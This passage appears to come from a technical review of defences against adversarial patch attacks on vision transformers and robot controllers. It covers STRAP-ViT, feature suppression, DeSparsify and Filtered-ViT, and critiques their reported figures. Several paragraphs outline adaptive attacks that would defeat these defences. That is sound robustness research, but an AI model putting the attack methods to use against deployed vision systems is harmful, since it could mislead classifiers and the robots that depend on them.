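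The attacks in this table weren't designed to evade the detector. Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker with complete knowledge of it, and report that ViTGuard withstood the attack. The ordinary attacks weren't especially strong, however. Their four-token run of Fu and colleagues' Patch-Fool left the ViT with 16-pixel patches at 15.1% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, while Du and colleagues' one-token run left a Base ViT at only 12.2% on ImageNet.

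### STRAP-ViT

*STRAP-ViT* looks for unusual content instead of unusual attention. It converts each token's vector into a set of positive shares p that sum to 1, using a softmax. It compares p with q, the average of these shares over clean images at the same position:

s = √( H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2 )

where H is entropy, which is higher when the shares are more even. The score is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they diverge. The defence selects the K tokens with the highest scores, where K is 2, 4 or 8. It then applies up to three operations to each one in random order: shrinking extreme values, contracting the vector, and passing it through another softmax. This requires no retraining.

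On clean ImageNet images, the defence lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy from 80.5% to 80.1%. A drop this small is plausible because transformers tolerate losing a few tokens. Against Brown and colleagues' type of attack with a 40×40 patch, the defence raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 3.6% to 78.8% and DINOv2's from 7.2% to 83.9%.

Several of the paper's results should be treated with caution. It states that the altered tokens should cover at least half of the patch. But in its test with two 40×40 patches, K was 4, and four tokens can cover at most 1,024 of the 3,200 patched pixels, or 32%. The results could still hold if the defence also altered other tokens above its threshold. Every figure for two, three and four patches is also identical to the corresponding figure for another attack that used a single patch, and one accuracy for DINOv2 is given as 100.3%, which is impossible.

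The paper does report an adaptive attack, which kept the patch's score below the highest score of any clean token and optimised the patch to survive all three operations. Accuracy fell by at most 15% relative to the clean baseline, compared with 1.3 to 4.4 points under ordinary single-patch attacks on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, so knowing the defence seems to have helped the attacker considerably.

A stronger adaptive attack may exist. If the defence always alters the K highest-scoring tokens, it can still alter up to K − 1 patch tokens when the patch scores just below the highest clean score. An attacker would need to keep the patch's scores below the K-th highest clean score, so that the defence alters only clean tokens. The random operations aren't a large obstacle, because three operations allow only 15 ordered combinations and an attacker can average over them. Random settings within each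 operation would make this harder.

### Suppressing a feature in robot controllers

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, defend two robot controllers, π₀.₅ and SmolVLA. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and found a feature that was active when a patch was in view. A separate linear classifier, called a probe, detects patches from the average of all the tokens. When it detects one, the defence subtracts part of the feature's contribution from every token, without locating the attacked ones.

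The table gives the share of successful attempts at ten simulated tasks, with 500 attempts per setting. In the attacked settings, the patch appeared 3 or 10 times during each attempt.

| Setting | π₀.₅, undefended | π₀.₅, defended | SmolVLA, undefended | SmolVLA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no patch | 54.4% | 54.6% | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| patch appears 3 times | 46.8% | 49.2% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
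| patch appears 10 times | 26.0% | 32.4% | 6.2% | 7.6% |

Only the 6.4-point gain is clearly larger than sampling error. In that setting, suppressing the feature with perfect patch detection gave a lower success rate (29.2%), so even this gain is uncertain. Suppressing the feature all the time cut π₀.₅'s success without a patch to 35.2%, which shows that the model also uses the feature for ordinary tasks. The main experiments include no adaptive attack, and Horiba and colleagues list unseen attacks as future work.

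### Attacking a token-dropping rule

Some transformers drop tokens to save computation rather than to defend against attacks. In *DeSparsify*, Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) attacked three such methods on DeiT-small. The attack makes the model keep tokens it would normally drop, while a second loss term preserves the original prediction. In the main test, the attacker could change every pixel of each image by at most 16/255. Without token dropping, the model needs 4.6 billion operations per image.

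| Method | What decides whether a token stays | Billions of operations, clean | Billions of operations, attacked | Tokens used, clean | Tokens used, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | the class token's attention | 3.09 | 4.20 | 54% | 88% |
| AdaViT | small added networks | 2.25 | 3.27 | 53% | 75% |
| A-ViT | one number in each token's vector | 3.57 | 4.60 | 72% | 100% |

Accuracy fell by at most about one point, so a user might notice only the extra computation. Energy use rose by 72% for ATS. A universal 64×64 patch in the corner also worked, and made A-ViT keep every token, but it was easier to notice because it cut accuracy with ATS to 4.6%.

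The attack works because the decision to drop a token depends on the image, so an attacker with the model's weights can use gradients to change that decision. A defence that drops tokens has the same weakness. An attacker could make the patch look ordinary, or make the object's tokens look suspicious so that the defence removes them instead. Yehezkel and colleagues show that attackers can manipulate token-dropping rules, but they attacked efficiency methods, so their success rates don't carry over to defences.

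Dropping tokens for efficiency, as ATS does, can also help a patch. ATS draws 197 samples in proportion to each token's score, which depends on the class token's attention, and keeps one copy of each token it draws. A patch holding half of the total score would use up about half of the samples, leaving at most about 100 distinct tokens. Yehezkel and colleagues didn't test a patch that exploits ATS in this way. ARMRO instead masks the tokens that attract the most attention.

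One proposed defence limits the number of tokens each layer may keep, based on the average for clean images. This cut the computation of ATS under attack from 4.20 to 3.17 billion operations, but it doesn't ensure that the model keeps the right tokens.

### Filtering pixels before the model sees them

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, address images with several patches. Their filter replaces each pixel with the colour z that minimises

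Σ wⱼ |z − xⱼ|

over the pixels xⱼ in a small window around it. This is a weighted median, which a few extreme pixels can't shift far. The weights wⱼ are larger for neighbours that are close, similar in colour or strongly attended. The filter combines windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, and a ViT then classifies the filtered image by a vote over strips.

A median filter removes outliers only while they are a minority of the pixels in its window. A patch covering 1% of a 224×224 image is about 22 pixels wide, and for 256 of its 484 pixels, even the widest window lies entirely inside the patch. The filter can blur the pattern there but can't recover the scene behind it. The attention weighting may also help the attack, because a patch that attracts attention gives its own pixels more weight.

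The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet. Khanal and colleagues count an image as correct only if the true class leads the strip vote by a margin based on how many strips a patch can touch.

| Patches in the corners | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed ViT, no filter | ResNet-50 with strip vote, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, 1% of the image | 53.2% | 43.8% | 30.2% |
| two, 1% each | 51.9% | 42.5% | 29.7% |
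| four, 1% each | 46.3% | 31.2% | 18.3% |
| one, 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 20.1% |

The filter helped most against four small patches and hardly at all against one large patch, as expected from the argument about medians. But corner patches are easy to defend against. If the strips are 19 pixels wide and wrap around the image, as in Salman and colleagues' method, four corner patches form one band 44 pixels wide and touch 62 of the 224 strips. Four patches in separate columns could touch 160 strips, too many for any image to pass the margin test.

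The required margin resembles a certificate, but it guarantees nothing if the attention weights come from the patched image, because a patch could then change the filtering anywhere. The reported clean accuracy is also hard to interpret, because it falls from 85.1% to 67.5% as the patch grows from 1% to 4%, although a clean image contains no patch. Khanal and colleagues report no adaptive attack, so it is unknown how well the filter works against a patch optimised with the filter in place, perhaps one with broad shapes that survive blurring.

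### What is specific to transformers

Defences that clean the pixels before classification can be used with any network. *STRAP-ViT* describes several, including Jedi, which finds areas of high entropy and fills them in with an autoencoder, and ODDR, which splits the image into segments and smooths those whose features are statistical outliers. On a ViT attacked with a 40×40 patch, Jedi kept 70.6% accuracy and ODDR 74.3%, against 78.8% for *STRAP-ViT*. The same comparison lists certified defences at 39% to 62.1%, but those figures are guarantees against any patch of a stated size, so they aren't directly comparable.

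STRAP-ViT computes its detection score before the first attention layer, when each token is only a weighted sum of the pixels in one square plus a position vector. A defender could therefore compute a similar score for each square of an image that a CNN will process. Khanal and colleagues' filter could also run in front of a CNN, but they tested ResNet-50 with only the strip vote, so their results don't separate the benefit of the filter from that of the transformer.

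Defences for transformers can use attention weights and drop tokens, neither of which is possible in CNNs. But dropping whole tokens is coarse. If a 16×16-pixel adversarial patch is centred on a crossing of grid lines, the defence must discard four tokens, or 1,024 pixels, to remove 256. Pixel cleaning can instead follow the patch's edges. None of these studies tested the same defence on a transformer and a similar CNN with adaptive attacks on both, so they can't show which kind of network is easier to protect this way.
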